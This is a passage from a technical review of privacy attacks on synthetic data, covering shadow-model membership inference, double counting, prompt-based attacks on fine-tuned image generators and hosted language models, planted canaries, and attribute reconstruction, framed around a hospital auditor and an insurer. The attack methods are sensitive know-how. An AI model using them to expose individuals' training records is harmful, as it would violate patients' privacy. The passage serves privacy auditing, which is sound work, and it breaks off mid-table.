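With ten columns, the peak keeps about 74% of its height if the blur is a quarter as wide as the original spread. If the blur is as wide as the spread, the peak keeps only about 3% and may disappear into the background. Neural networks don't blur all columns equally, but the calculation shows how a surrogate that looks accurate column by column can lose the peak left by a memorised person.

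The surrogate can also overfit. If it trains for a long time on a small file, it memorises the synthetic rows, including those unrelated to any particular patient. A low loss then shows little more than that the target is close to a synthetic row, and the attacker could have measured that distance directly.

In the FERMI experiments, the single-table attack on the Californian data identified 64% of members at a 10% false positive rate when it used the generator's parameters, but only 35% when it used a surrogate. Part of this drop is due to the surrogate and part to the samples, which may not contain everything the generator memorized.

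Research on distillation, where a "student" model is trained on a "teacher" model's output, suggests that this indirect training does little by itself to protect the teacher's private data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, found that attacks on that data can succeed even when the student is never trained on the teacher's predictions for the private records, as long as it is trained on other predictions that those records strongly influenced. The attacks worked best when the student's and teacher's data were similar, as synthetic and real records are supposed to be. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, report that language-model students can expose records given to their teachers even when the usual losses show little sign of it. In both studies, the student learns from the teacher's predictions, which carry more information than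 a table of samples.

The hospital's auditor can find out what limits a surrogate attack by running it on both the file intended for release and a much larger set of samples from the same generator. If the attack succeeds only on the larger set, the file's small size provides much of the protection, which the hospital would lose by opening a sampling interface or publishing more files from the same generator. If the attack fails on both but succeeds when given the generator's parameters, the surrogate may be smoothing the leak away. The auditor should then try a more detailed surrogate and the direct distance attacks before concluding that the samples are safe.

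## Building shadow models from synthetic records

A surrogate gives the insurer a score for its applicant, but not the score she would have received as a non-member. Shadow models supply that comparison. The attacker repeats the hospital's whole procedure many times on practice data, includes the target record in half of the runs, and learns how the record's presence changes the output. The practice data is normally made up of real records like the hospital's, but Guépin and colleagues tried using synthetic records instead.

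### The standard attack

Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, give a clear account of the method. If the hospital trained its generator on 1,000 patients, it works like this:

1. Draw several thousand shadow datasets of 999 records each from the auxiliary data.
2. Add the target record to half of them, and a random other record to the rest.
3. Fit the hospital's type of generator to each shadow dataset, and draw a synthetic "shadow file" from each generator.
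4. Turn each shadow file into a list of features that might reveal the target's presence.
5. Train a classifier to tell from the features whether the target was in the shadow dataset.
6. Compute the same features for the hospital's published file and run the classifier on them.

The most successful version, from Houssiau and colleagues, uses features that count the synthetic rows matching some of the target's values. For a man of 38 with breast cancer, the attacker might count the synthetic men, the synthetic men with breast cancer, and the synthetic breast cancer patients in his district. For numeric columns, Meeus and colleagues count the rows at or below the target's value. A table with 17 columns has 131,072 possible combinations of columns, and the attack uses up to 100,000 of them, chosen at random.

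If the generator preserves a count, adding the man raises it by about one. The classifier can detect this only if the count varies little for other reasons. The count also varies because each shadow dataset contains different people and each generator samples at random. For a combination with *c* matching rows on average, these two sources together give a standard deviation of roughly √(2*c*). With an average of 50 matching rows, that is about 10, which hides a shift of one. With an average of 0.5, it is about one, the same size as the shift. Rare combinations therefore provide most of the evidence, and people with many of them are the most exposed.

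Meeus and colleagues also built an attack using a neural network that takes the synthetic rows themselves as input, rather than ready-made counts. The network learns which rows matter for the target and combines them into a single prediction. They found the counting attack more accurate, but the neural attack is useful for checking whether a result depends on the choice of features.

In the experiments by Guépin and colleagues, running the attack on one record took between 1.5 and 6 hours, so testing all 1,000 people in a training set could take 250 days. An insurer testing only one applicant would have more trouble finding the auxiliary data than running the attack. The attacker with real auxiliary data had 10,000 or 50,000 records, 10 to 50 times the size of the training set.

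### Replacing the real records

With query access, the attacker draws 20,000 records from the target generator and uses them in place of the auxiliary data. Each shadow dataset is a random selection of these synthetic records, plus either the target record or another record.

An attacker who has only the published file has 1,000 rows, and any 999 of them would be almost the whole file. The attacker therefore fits a second generator to the published file and fills the shadow datasets with new samples from that generator. These samples are separated from the real patients by two fitted generators, and the shadow files are separated from them by three.

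Guépin and colleagues tested both versions on a UK census table and a US one. The generators were BayNet, a Bayesian network, and Synthpop, which fills in one column after another using decision trees. Each training set had 1,000 records, and the attacker built 2,000 shadow datasets. The targets were the ten records in each table that lay farthest from their nearest neighbours. The researchers tested each target against 100 generators, about half of which were trained on data that included it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

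| Source of the shadow datasets | Correct, counting attack | Correct, neural attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real auxiliary data | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| Samples drawn on request | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Published file only | 62.8% | 60.2% |

Each average covers about 4,000 guesses, so luck can't explain even the lowest figure. Using only the published file, both attacks kept a little under half the advantage over random guessing that they had with real data. That is a substantial loss, but the attacker no longer needs thousands of real patients' records.

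Guépin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the loss. First, the synthetic records don't represent the population perfectly, so the classifier trains on shadow files that differ somewhat from the file it must classify. Second, the synthetic records may already contain traces of the target.

### Counting the target twice

The classifier is supposed to learn the difference between output produced with the target and output produced without it. But if the target was a member, the attacker's synthetic records already reflect its presence, and these records are used to build both the shadow datasets that include the target and those that don't. Guépin and colleagues call this double counting.

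A simplified example shows how much harm it can do. Suppose the hospital's file would contain three rows with the man's rare combination of values if the training data included him, and two if it didn't. Suppose also that every new generator preserves such counts exactly.

| The man was | Published file | Shadow files without him | Shadow files with him | Attacker's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
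| not a member | 2 | 2 | 3 | not a member (right) |
| a member | 3 | 3 | 4 | not a member (wrong) |

The attacker looks for one more row matching the target than there are in the shadow files made without adding his record. But if the target was a member, those shadow files already include the extra row. The attack therefore classifies him as a non-member whether or not he was one, which is no better than guessing.

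The real attacks did better than this, perhaps because generators don't preserve counts exactly. Suppose that each fit carries over only 40% of the man's extra row, while the two ordinary rows survive. If he was a member, the published file contains 2.4 matching rows on average. With query access, the shadow files average 2.16 matching rows when his record is left out of their training data, because the second fit keeps only 40% of the remaining 0.4, and 2.56 when his record is added. The published file is closer to 2.56, so the attacker correctly identifies him as a member.

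If each fit carried over 70% of the extra row, the published file would contain 2.7 matching rows, and the shadow files 2.49 or 3.19. The attacker would wrongly conclude that he was not a member. In this simple model, the attack fails whenever a fit preserves more than half of the trace, so double counting harms the attack most when the generator leaks the most. An attacker with only the published file is less affected, because the second generator weakens the trace again before the attacker builds the shadow datasets from it. This may be one reason why the attacker lost so little accuracy without query access.

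A real classifier combines thousands of noisy counts, so its limit may not be exactly 50%. But the example suggests that double counting mainly makes the attack miss members rather than wrongly flag non-members. Guépin and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether this happened. An auditor who repeats the attack should report the two kinds of error separately.

### The artificial upper bound

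Guépin and colleagues measured how much double counting reduces accuracy by removing it artificially. Whenever the target was in a generator's training data, they fitted a twin generator to the same data with another record in the target's place. The attacker built its shadow datasets from the twin's samples, then judged the original generator's output. In the example, the shadow files would contain two or three matching rows, and a published file with three would correctly indicate membership.

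The counting attack's accuracy rose to 85.8% and the neural attack's to 81.2%, both about nine points higher than with real auxiliary data. This is likely because the twin learned from the other 999 people in the training set, so the shadow files reflect that particular group. Real auxiliary records come from different people, which adds variation unrelated to the target.

No real attacker could do this. Training the twin requires the hospital's private records, and the researchers supplied the twin only when the target was a member, which is what the attacker is trying to find out. A better classifier might also exceed the 85.8%, which is called an upper bound but is only what one attack achieved without double counting.

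### Attempts to get around the problem

Guépin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could delete the synthetic records closest to the target before building the shadow datasets, but warn that this could introduce bias. In the example, the published file contains two matching rows even if the man was not a member. After the deletion, shadow files made without his record would contain no matching rows and those made with it would contain one, so the published file would look like proof of membership.

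The attacker would need to delete only the row that the man's presence added, which requires knowing how common such men are. Reference data provide this information, but an attacker with only samples lacks it.

Guépin and colleagues also propose running the classifier on several sets of samples from the same generator and combining the results. This would reduce the random variation in the counts, but the target's trace would still be in both halves of the shadow datasets. They tested neither idea, and no solution for tables seems to have been published since. *MIA-EPT*, a shadow-model attack from 2025, still gives the attacker real auxiliary data.

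One later attack avoids the problem, but only for an unusual kind of release. Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, studied "blurring models", which take in real people's movements and put out altered versions, one for each original. Here a member is someone whose movements the owner fed into the model to produce the release. The attacker has only the released file and proceeds as follows:

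1. Split the released file into three parts.
2. Train a shadow blurring model on the first part, and use it to blur the second.
3. Measure how close the second and third parts lie to the blurred output. The second part stands in for members and the third for non-members.
4. Set a threshold halfway between the two average distances.
5. Call the target a member if the closest record in the released file is within the threshold.

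On a dataset of check-ins in New York, this attack was right 98.5% of the time against LSTM-TrajGAN, the same as when the attacker had real auxiliary data. Against exGAN, accuracy fell from 80% with real auxiliary data to 70% without it. Double counting doesn't affect this attack in the same way because the attacker never adds the target to a shadow dataset, and learns one general threshold instead of the effect of a particular person.

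The high accuracy is probably due more to how blurring models work than to the attack itself. Every released record is a distorted copy of someone's real movements, so a member nearly always has a close match. When a generator instead samples new patients from a fitted distribution, its records don't each correspond to one real person.

### How far the results apply

The attacks by Guépin and colleagues require the attacker to know the fitting algorithm, which Ward and colleagues consider unrealistic. The targets were also very unusual. A random sample of 1,000 people from the UK census table would include any of its ten targets less than 2% of the time. When Meeus and colleagues ran the counting attack with real auxiliary data, its average AUC was 0.80 to 0.88 for records chosen this way and 0.54 to 0.73 for random ones. The 62.8% is therefore evidence that a published file can expose unusual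 people, but it doesn't estimate the average patient's risk.

Synthpop and BayNet may also leak more than most generators. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) ran the counting attack with real auxiliary data against several generators trained on 1,000 records from the US census table. Against the most isolated record, the AUC was 0.83 for BayNet and 0.79 for Synthpop, but 0.63 for ARF, which uses random forests, and 0.59 for CTGAN. If an attacker using synthetic records again loses about half the advantage, little would remain against ARF or CTGAN.

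Larger training sets should also make the attack harder. A combination of values that occurs once in 1,000 records occurs about 100 times in 100,000, and ordinary variation in that count hides the one record a person adds. The attacker has to use rarer combinations, which involve more columns, and the generator may not reproduce them.

Finally, the attacker has to train new shadow models for every release, because shadow datasets made from a generator's own samples are specific to that generator. With real auxiliary data, one set of shadow models works against any generator that uses the same algorithm, population and training-set size. Using synthetic records, an insurer with one applicant and one file needs about 2,000 fits. Measuring accuracy across 100 generators took 200,000 fits per target, compared with 2,100 when the attacker had real data.

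The hospital's auditor can avoid some of this work by running the standard attack on real held-out records, if there are enough of them. In these experiments, the standard attack was more accurate than either practical synthetic-only version, so it gives a cautious estimate of what an attacker with only synthetic records could currently achieve.

Scassola and colleagues, who work for a company with its own generator, propose a test that requires training the audited generator only twice, compared with 1,200 times for a single shadow-model attack in their setup. The auditor trains the generator on two different sets of patients, then trains a classifier to distinguish the two synthetic files. If the classifier can also identify which set a real patient came from, the generator leaks.

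Across datasets and generators, the test's results had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the shadow-model attack's results for a typical record, but only 0.17 for the most isolated record. The test may therefore help the hospital compare generators, but it could easily miss the risk to the man with breast cancer.

### Manufacturing the missing patients

An attacker could also get practice records from a source other than the target generator. Guépin and colleagues recount that early attacks on classifiers used artificial data. One method built records from known frequencies for each column. Another searched for suitable records step by step, but later work found it effective only when every column was binary.

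In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used general-purpose generative models to attack image and text classifiers without collecting any real data. They generated examples of each class and discarded those that the target classifier labelled differently. To get less clear-cut cases, they gradually added noise to some examples until the classifier's label changed. Finally, they removed examples with unusual classifier outputs. They report results comparable to those of attackers with access to the training data and parameters.

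An insurer couldn't use this method directly, because every stage after the first prompt depends on the target classifier's responses, and a published table can't be queried. The insurer could still use a language model to generate records for thousands of plausible cancer patients and build its shadow datasets from them. Unless the language model had seen the applicant's record, that record couldn't have influenced the generated ones, so there would be no double counting.

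However, the made-up patients would have to include rare cases at very close to their true frequency. Suppose that they included six men like the one in the example per 1,000 patients, when the true figure is two. The shadow files would contain six or seven matching rows, and the published file two or three. The attacker would probably conclude that the man was not a member, even if he was. Adjusting the made-up patients to match the published file would correct the frequencies, but it would also reintroduce any trace of him in that file. Official cancer statistics would be a safer guide, at least for combinations of a few columns. There seems to be no published test of this approach against a tabular generator.

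Synthetic records can also contain traces of the model that generated them. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, where they estimated what share of an image collection had been used to train a model. They needed non-members for comparison, so they used another generator to redraw each image.

If both generators are diffusion models, the target model reconstructs the redrawn images unusually well, whether or not it saw the originals in training. Łapacz and colleagues therefore redraw the images with a different type of generator. They also pass the original images through that generator's encoder and decoder, so that both sets have similar flaws. For one large model, their estimates of the share were off by about six percentage points on average.

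Their method needs access to the model and tests whole collections, so it wouldn't help an insurer with one applicant and one file. But the same bias could affect the diffusion surrogates that attackers train on synthetic tables. Synthetic patients from a diffusion generator might have low losses on such a surrogate and be mistaken for members. The hospital's auditor should therefore use real held-out patients as non-members rather than synthetic ones.

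## Image and text generators that answer prompts

An attacker usually has to take whatever records a tabular generator produces. Many image and text generators also accept a prompt, such as a caption or the opening of a letter, which lets the attacker steer the output towards the target. Suppose one in 10,000 of a hospital's synthetic chest X-rays shows both a pacemaker and fluid around the left lung. An insurer drawing X-rays at random would need about 10,000 to see one such case, but if it can prompt for that combination, nearly every image is relevant.

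The number of samples an attack needs matters most for diffusion models, which take dozens of steps to produce each image. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (Pang and Wang, 2025) points out that GAN-Leaks and the Monte Carlo count work best with about 100,000 samples, which would take too long to draw from such a model.

However, the attacker has to know or guess a suitable prompt, and still needs a comparison. Any good generator will produce a scan showing a pacemaker and fluid on request, so the insurer has to judge whether the output resembles the applicant's scan more closely than it would if the hospital had left her out of the training data.

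### Comparing images made from the target's caption

Pang and Wang attacked copies of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, after fine-tuning them on small collections of captioned pictures. Most of their tests used 100 training images and passed over them 500 times. The attack works like this:

1. Take the target image's caption. If only the image is available, have a captioning model write one.
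2. Submit the caption to the target generator several times.
3. Convert the target image and each output into lists of numbers, using a pretrained network that responds to what a picture shows more than to its exact pixels.
4. Measure how similar each output is to the target, and average the results.
5. Decide whether the similarities look like those of a member. The most accurate version uses a classifier trained on a shadow model's members and non-members.

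All four scenarios that Pang and Wang tested require auxiliary images, because the attacker trains the shadow model on them. The scenarios differ in whether some of these images are known members and whether the attacker has the target's caption.

| Scenario | Target's caption | Auxiliary images | AUC, faces | AUC, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Known | Half come from the target's training set | 0.93 | 0.92 |
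| II | Guessed | Half come from the target's training set | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| III | Known | Similar images, none from the training set | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| IV | Guessed | Similar images, none from the training set | 0.93 | 0.76 |

The attacker doesn't need to know the generator's design. When Pang and Wang used a different image generator as the shadow model, the AUC fell by at most 0.08.

Having to guess the caption barely reduces the attack's performance in the table, but only because the attacker had fine-tuned the captioning model on auxiliary images and their captions. With an off-the-shelf captioning model, the AUC in scenario IV was only 0.60 on faces and 0.65 on everyday photographs. An insurer that had an applicant's mammogram but had never seen how the hospital's radiologists word their reports would be in a similar position.

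The simplest version of the attack, which skips the classifier and compares the average similarity with a threshold, gives some idea of what is possible without auxiliary images. These images help to set the threshold, but they shouldn't affect which targets score highest. With known captions, this version had an AUC of 0.82 on faces and 0.69 on a more varied collection of pictures. However, without auxiliary images, an insurer with only one applicant would still have no threshold to compare the score with.

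These generators had also trained on each picture 500 times, which encourages memorisation. The attacks became more accurate with more passes over the data and less accurate with larger training sets. With 1,000 images, the classifier was still right more than 60% of the time when the attacker knew the caption.

Pang and Wang's mathematical argument for the attack covers only part of it. The argument relies on the fact that diffusion models tend to reconstruct members more accurately from noisy copies, but the attack supplies only the caption, and the generator starts from pure noise rather than a noisy copy of the target. The case for the attack therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

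Training with differential privacy (ε from 1 to 10) made the attack ineffective. However, the images then looked much like those from Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning, so the generator may have learned little from the private pictures.

### Attacking without the target's caption

The attack by Zhang and colleagues doesn't need the target's caption. The attacker trains a classifier to tell generated images from those in a similar public collection. If the generator requires text, the attacker prompts it with captions from that collection. The trained classifier can score any number of targets without further queries, but the attacker loses the benefit of steering the samples toward a particular target.

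This attack had an AUC above 0.90 against a text-to-image model trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, but the non-members again came from a different collection. When Pang and Wang tried the attack on their face generator, with members and non-members from the same collection, its AUC was 0.49. They attribute this result to the limited number of samples, though the shared source may explain it equally well.

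### Images from pre-training

Fine-tuning on 100 pictures leaves a much stronger trace than pre-training, where a model learns from a vast collection and may see each picture only a few times. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this weaker trace by changing the caption. They reasoned that when the wording changes slightly, a model will still produce something close to a picture it has memorised, but its output for an unfamiliar picture will drift.

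The SD-MIA attack uses a language model to rewrite the target image's caption in three ways. For "a lighthouse at dusk", it might change the wording ("a lighthouse in the evening"), the style ("a watercolour of a lighthouse at dusk") or the content ("a windmill at dusk"). The attacker generates ten images from each new caption and measures their similarity to the target, keeping only the best matches because the model may reproduce a memorised picture only occasionally. The score is this similarity minus the similarity obtained with the original caption. SD-MIA needs no auxiliary images or shadow models, so it is closer to a sample-only attack than the other two.

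On three early versions of Stable Diffusion, SD-MIA had an AUC of about 0.66 and identified 14% to 17% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Pang and Wang's attack had an AUC of about 0.60. The size of this gap is uncertain because Qi and colleagues describe Pang and Wang's attack as feeding the target image back into the generator, but the original version submits only a caption.

As with other attacks, groups are easier to identify than single records. SD-MIA's AUC exceeded 0.95 on sets of 30 pictures, which is about what simple statistics would predict. If scores follow bell curves of equal width and the pictures are independent, averaging 30 scores raises an AUC of 0.66 to about 0.99. A hospital that trains on many scans per patient should therefore test each patient's scans as a set as well as individually, although one person's scans resemble each other and so add less evidence than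 unrelated pictures would.

### When only synthetic text is public

If a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its clinic letters and publishes only a file of synthetic letters, outsiders can't prompt the model. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a file reveals about which texts were in the training data. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on film-review excerpts or news articles, and had it write as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

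The test for leaks used canaries, which are artificial records that an auditor adds to the training data to see whether an attack can detect them. For each generator, 1,000 canaries were prepared and about half were inserted, 12 times each in the main test.

The best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic file. It estimates the probability that word *b* follows word *a* as

*P*(*b* | *a*) = [*C*(*a*, *b*) + 1] / [*C*(*a*) + *V*],

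where *C* counts occurrences in the file and *V* is the number of different words. Multiplying these probabilities along the canary gives its likelihood. The auditor divides this by the canary's average likelihood in files from four reference models, two trained with the canary and two without.

Suppose that "malignant" occurs 200 times in a file with 20,000 different words, and that "phyllodes", a rare tumour type, follows it three times. The estimated probability is 4/20,200. If the pair occurred only once in each reference file, the average estimate across those files would be 2/20,200, so two extra occurrences would double this part of the canary's score.

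The table compares this attack with one that can query the fine-tuned model and see the probabilities it gives to each word.

| Canaries | AUC with model access | AUC with synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film-review excerpts | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Unusual film-review text | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary news text | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Unusual news text | 0.996 | 0.65 |

A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model.

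Searching the file for copied passages would have missed most of this leak. In a later test with 50-word canaries, about 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary was a member, and 28.0 when it wasn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case. Attacks based on the most similar synthetic texts had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.60, worse than counting word pairs. Edit distance, which exposed copied digits in tables, would probably work poorly here too.

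#### Which canaries reveal the leak

Auditors of language models usually plant very strange text, called canaries, because models memorise it most distinctly. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that this works when the attacker can query the model. When the attacker has only synthetic text, strangeness weakens the attack, because the stranger the canary, the less likely the model is to produce anything like it when asked for an ordinary review. For the strangest canaries, which were close to random words, the attack did little better than guessing.

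Meeus and colleagues therefore propose canaries with a normal beginning and a strange ending. The hospital could plant a letter that opens like an ordinary referral and then describes a very unlikely course of treatment. The normal opening makes the model more likely to start generating such a letter, and the strange ending gives it something distinctive to memorise.

On film reviews, the AUC was 0.76 for canaries with 30 ordinary words out of 50, compared with 0.67 for fully artificial canaries and 0.74 for fully ordinary ones. On news, the best mixed canaries reached 0.72, compared with 0.69 for fully artificial and 0.68 for fully ordinary ones. The improvement disappears at a 1% false positive rate, where fully ordinary canaries did best on reviews and fully artificial ones did best on news. However, with about 500 non-members, a 1% rate is only five false accusations. An auditor would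 do well to plant all three kinds.

These results show what an auditor could do more than what an outsider such as an insurer could, because the reference models were trained on the private data, which an insurer doesn't have. A real letter may also appear only once in the training data, although notes that doctors copy from one visit to the next could appear many times.

### When a hosted model returns only text

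If the hospital lets outsiders use the model itself, an attacker can supply the opening of a real letter and see how the model continues it. Many hosted models return only text, not the probabilities that older attacks rely on, so the attacker has to estimate from repeated samples whether the letter was in the training data.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the model the first half of a text and sample 50 or 100 continuations. For each continuation, they compute the share of words in the real second half that belong to a run of at least *L* words also found in that continuation. The text's score is the highest of these shares.

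Suppose a letter ends "declined surgery and moved to Porto to live with her sister", and the model generates "accepted chemotherapy and moved to Porto last spring". Both contain the run "and moved to Porto". With *L* = 3, this run covers four of the 11 words in the letter's ending, for a score of 0.36.

When an attack samples a whole continuation, one early difference from the real text can change everything after it. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) avoids this problem with an attack called SimMIA. For each word in the text, SimMIA gives the model the real text before it, samples only the next word and checks how similar the sample is to the real word.

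Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, turn such samples into an estimate of the text's likelihood. If the model produces the real next word in 30 of 100 samples, its estimated probability is 0.3, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score *L*₀ for the whole text. The attacker repeats the process after putting several known non-members in front of the text, which gives *L*_N, and again with known members, which gives *L*_M. The final score is

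(*L*_N − *L*_M) / *L*₀.

*L*₀ is negative, so the score is high when the text is easier to predict after known members than after known non-members.

On short Wikipedia passages, this attack had an AUC of 0.91 against GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 against Claude Haiku 4.5, all commercial models from 2025. Testing each model on fewer than 250 passages took about 240,000 requests and cost $78 to $267, or at most about a dollar per passage.

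The attack depends heavily on its auxiliary data, the known members and non-members. Against the open model Pythia, the AUC was about 0.85 with seven examples of each and 0.55 to 0.62 with none. Artificial examples gave 0.75, while correctly labelled examples from a different kind of text gave 0.57.

### Detecting the date instead of the training data

The main objection to these results is that members and non-members often differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers guess from dates. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written after 2023 as non-members. A passage about a 2024 election can be identified as a non-member from its text alone, without querying the model. It is also harder for an older model to continue, whether or not that model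 was trained on the pre-2017 articles.

The examples that Niu and colleagues place before each text could make this problem worse. If the known non-members are all recent articles, another recent article may be easier to predict after them because it shares their subjects and style. The score would then separate old articles from new ones even if the model had memorised nothing.

Hallinan and colleagues controlled for subject matter by comparing old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. They used only pairs that differed by substantial rewriting and were within 20% of each other in length. The table shows the AUC of their attack on this benchmark and on one that separates different articles by date.

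| Model | Different articles, old and new | Same articles, old and new versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Most of the apparent success against GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. The choice of benchmark also reverses which models look more exposed. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models resist these attacks better, which fits the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column the newer models look far more exposed than GPT-3.5.

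The control may also overcorrect. If an article was rewritten in 2020 and has barely changed since, its latest version would count as a non-member, although GPT-4 could have trained on nearly the same text. This would lower the AUC most for models with recent training data, which might explain part of the apparent improvement in newer models.

A cleaner comparison is possible when a model's developers publish their training data along with a test set drawn at random from the same source, as Pythia's developers did. On that split, the attack by Hallinan and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.54 against four sizes of Pythia. Even attacks that used the model's probabilities reached at most 0.62. Sampling text therefore reveals little about whether most individual documents were in the pre-training data.

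Fine-tuned models seem easier to attack, but the evidence has a similar flaw. Hallinan and colleagues report AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85 for text used to fine-tune the TÜLU family of models. The non-members came from other datasets that TÜLU's developers had considered and rejected, so the attack could have detected differences between datasets rather than membership.

The same problem can occur with images. In a case study of generators that imitate particular artists, Pang and Wang compared the output with the artists' real works, which they counted as members, and used unrelated pictures as non-members. A generator that had learned van Gogh's style without memorising any of his paintings would therefore have seemed to leak his work.

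One way to look for such differences is to train a classifier to tell members from non-members without access to the target model. Qi and colleagues did this for their two image benchmarks, and the classifier was right only 52% and 53% of the time. This is reassuring, but their simple classifier might have missed subtler differences, and it was given the pictures without their captions. In their tests on commercial generators, the members were only presumed to be members, because outsiders can't confirm which pictures those companies used.

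The hospital's auditor can avoid most of these problems by choosing the held-out letters or scans at random and keeping all of each patient's records on the same side of the split. Training on letters up to 2024 and holding out those from 2025 would recreate the Wikipedia problem, since a new drug or a redesigned letter template alone could distinguish the two groups.

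## Measuring whether a hidden attribute leaks

An attribute inference attack can succeed using general patterns alone. If 80% of the smokers in the synthetic file have lung disease, an insurer can guess that an applicant who smokes has it too, and will probably be right whether or not she was a patient at the hospital.

The attribute therefore leaks only to the extent that using the target's own record made the guess more accurate:

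leakage = P(correct guess | her record was used) − P(correct guess | it was not)

Suppose an auditor runs the attack on 1,000 patients from the training data and 1,000 held-out patients, and 60% of all patients have lung disease. The attack correctly guesses whether a patient has the disease for 860 of the training patients and 800 of the held-out patients. The apparent leakage depends on what the auditor compares with the 86% accuracy on training patients.

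| Baseline | Accuracy | Apparent leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 36 points |
| Always guessing "lung disease" | 60% | 26 points |
| The same attack on held-out patients | 80% | 6 points |

Only the measure in the last row matches the definition. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) also endorses this kind of baseline.

### Guessing from the synthetic table

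The simplest attacks need only the synthetic file and the target's known attributes. An attacker can find the synthetic record closest to the target on those attributes and copy its hidden value, or take a vote among several close records. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) also describes attackers who look for a group of synthetic records that match the target and share the same hidden value.

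Alternatively, the attacker trains a model on the synthetic table to predict the hidden column from the known columns, then applies it to the target. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, used a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict categories and linear regression to predict numbers.

More elaborate attacks do only slightly better than a random forest. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, ran 14 attacks on the output of 13 methods, including two that edit real records instead of generating new ones. Their score gives more credit for guessing rare values, and a perfect attack scores 100. On US census data, always guessing the most common value scored about 10, a random forest averaged 26.5, and the best attack averaged 28.2. The best attack starts with the random forest's guesses and adjusts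 them so that the values in the hidden columns are consistent with each other.

The choice of generator mattered far more. The same random forest scored 16.0 against MST with strong differential privacy and 38.9 against TabDDPM, a diffusion model.

Knowing more attributes also helps the attacker, but the gain shrinks. Going from three known attributes to six raised the random forest's score by 15.5 points, while going from six to ten added only 2.7. One "hidden" column in these tests, years of education, recoded the qualification column that the attacker already knew. The random forest scored 90 on the hidden column against TabDDPM. An auditor should remove such duplicates before testing, because a high score on them is not evidence of a privacy leak.

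Golob, Pentyala and De Cock attacked both members and non-members to find out how much of the attackers' success came from memorisation. The table shows the results for guessing whether someone had a high income, averaged over three attacks. The generators had 1,000 training records, the attacker knew every other column, and always giving the same answer would score 50.

| Generator | Members | Non-members | Gap |
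|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| ARF | 65.9 | 63.6 | 2.3 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |
| TVAE | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |

The attacker learned about as much from TabDDPM as from Synthpop about people outside the data, but only TabDDPM clearly revealed more about its own training records. The other gaps could easily be due to chance.

Synthpop may still expose some people despite its small gap. An average over 1,000 people can hide a leak that affects only a few of them, and membership attacks on isolated records have succeeded against Synthpop.

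Attribute and membership attacks can also expose different people. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock ranked 10,000 of TabDDPM's training records by how accurately they could reconstruct the hidden values, and again by distance to the nearest synthetic record. About a third of the records were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. If the rankings were unrelated, half would be. The distance attack picked out fairly typical people whose records the generator had nearly copied, while reconstruction picked out unusual people without close copies. An auditor who runs only one kind of attack could miss the people the other would expose.

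### Solving for everyone's hidden value at once

The attacks above infer one person's value at a time. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, instead infer the hidden values of everyone in the training data together. Their attacker has the synthetic file and every column of the real table except the hidden yes-or-no column, and needs no reference data or knowledge of the generator.

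The attack works like this:

1. Choose many questions that combine two known attributes with the hidden one, such as "what share of smokers over 70 have lung disease?"
2. Answer each question from the synthetic file, then multiply the share by the number of real patients in that group. The attacker can count these patients because it has their known attributes. The result, *r*_j, estimates how many patients in group *j* have lung disease.
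3. Give each real patient *i* an unknown value *t*_i between 0 and 1, and find the values that together come closest to all the estimates:

   minimise Σ_j | *r*_j − Σ_{i in group j} *t*_i |

4. Round the target's value to 0 ("no") or 1 ("yes").

Step 3 is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Even with 100,000 questions and a million synthetic records, one attack took less than 20 minutes.

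Step 2 uses shares because the synthetic file may contain slightly too many or too few smokers over 70. The attacker knows the real number, so it can remove this error. This correction raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points over using the synthetic counts directly.

#### A case with four patients

Suppose the training data contain four patients, and the attacker wants to know which of them have lung disease. To keep the example small, each question uses one known attribute.

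| Patient | Sex | Age | Smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
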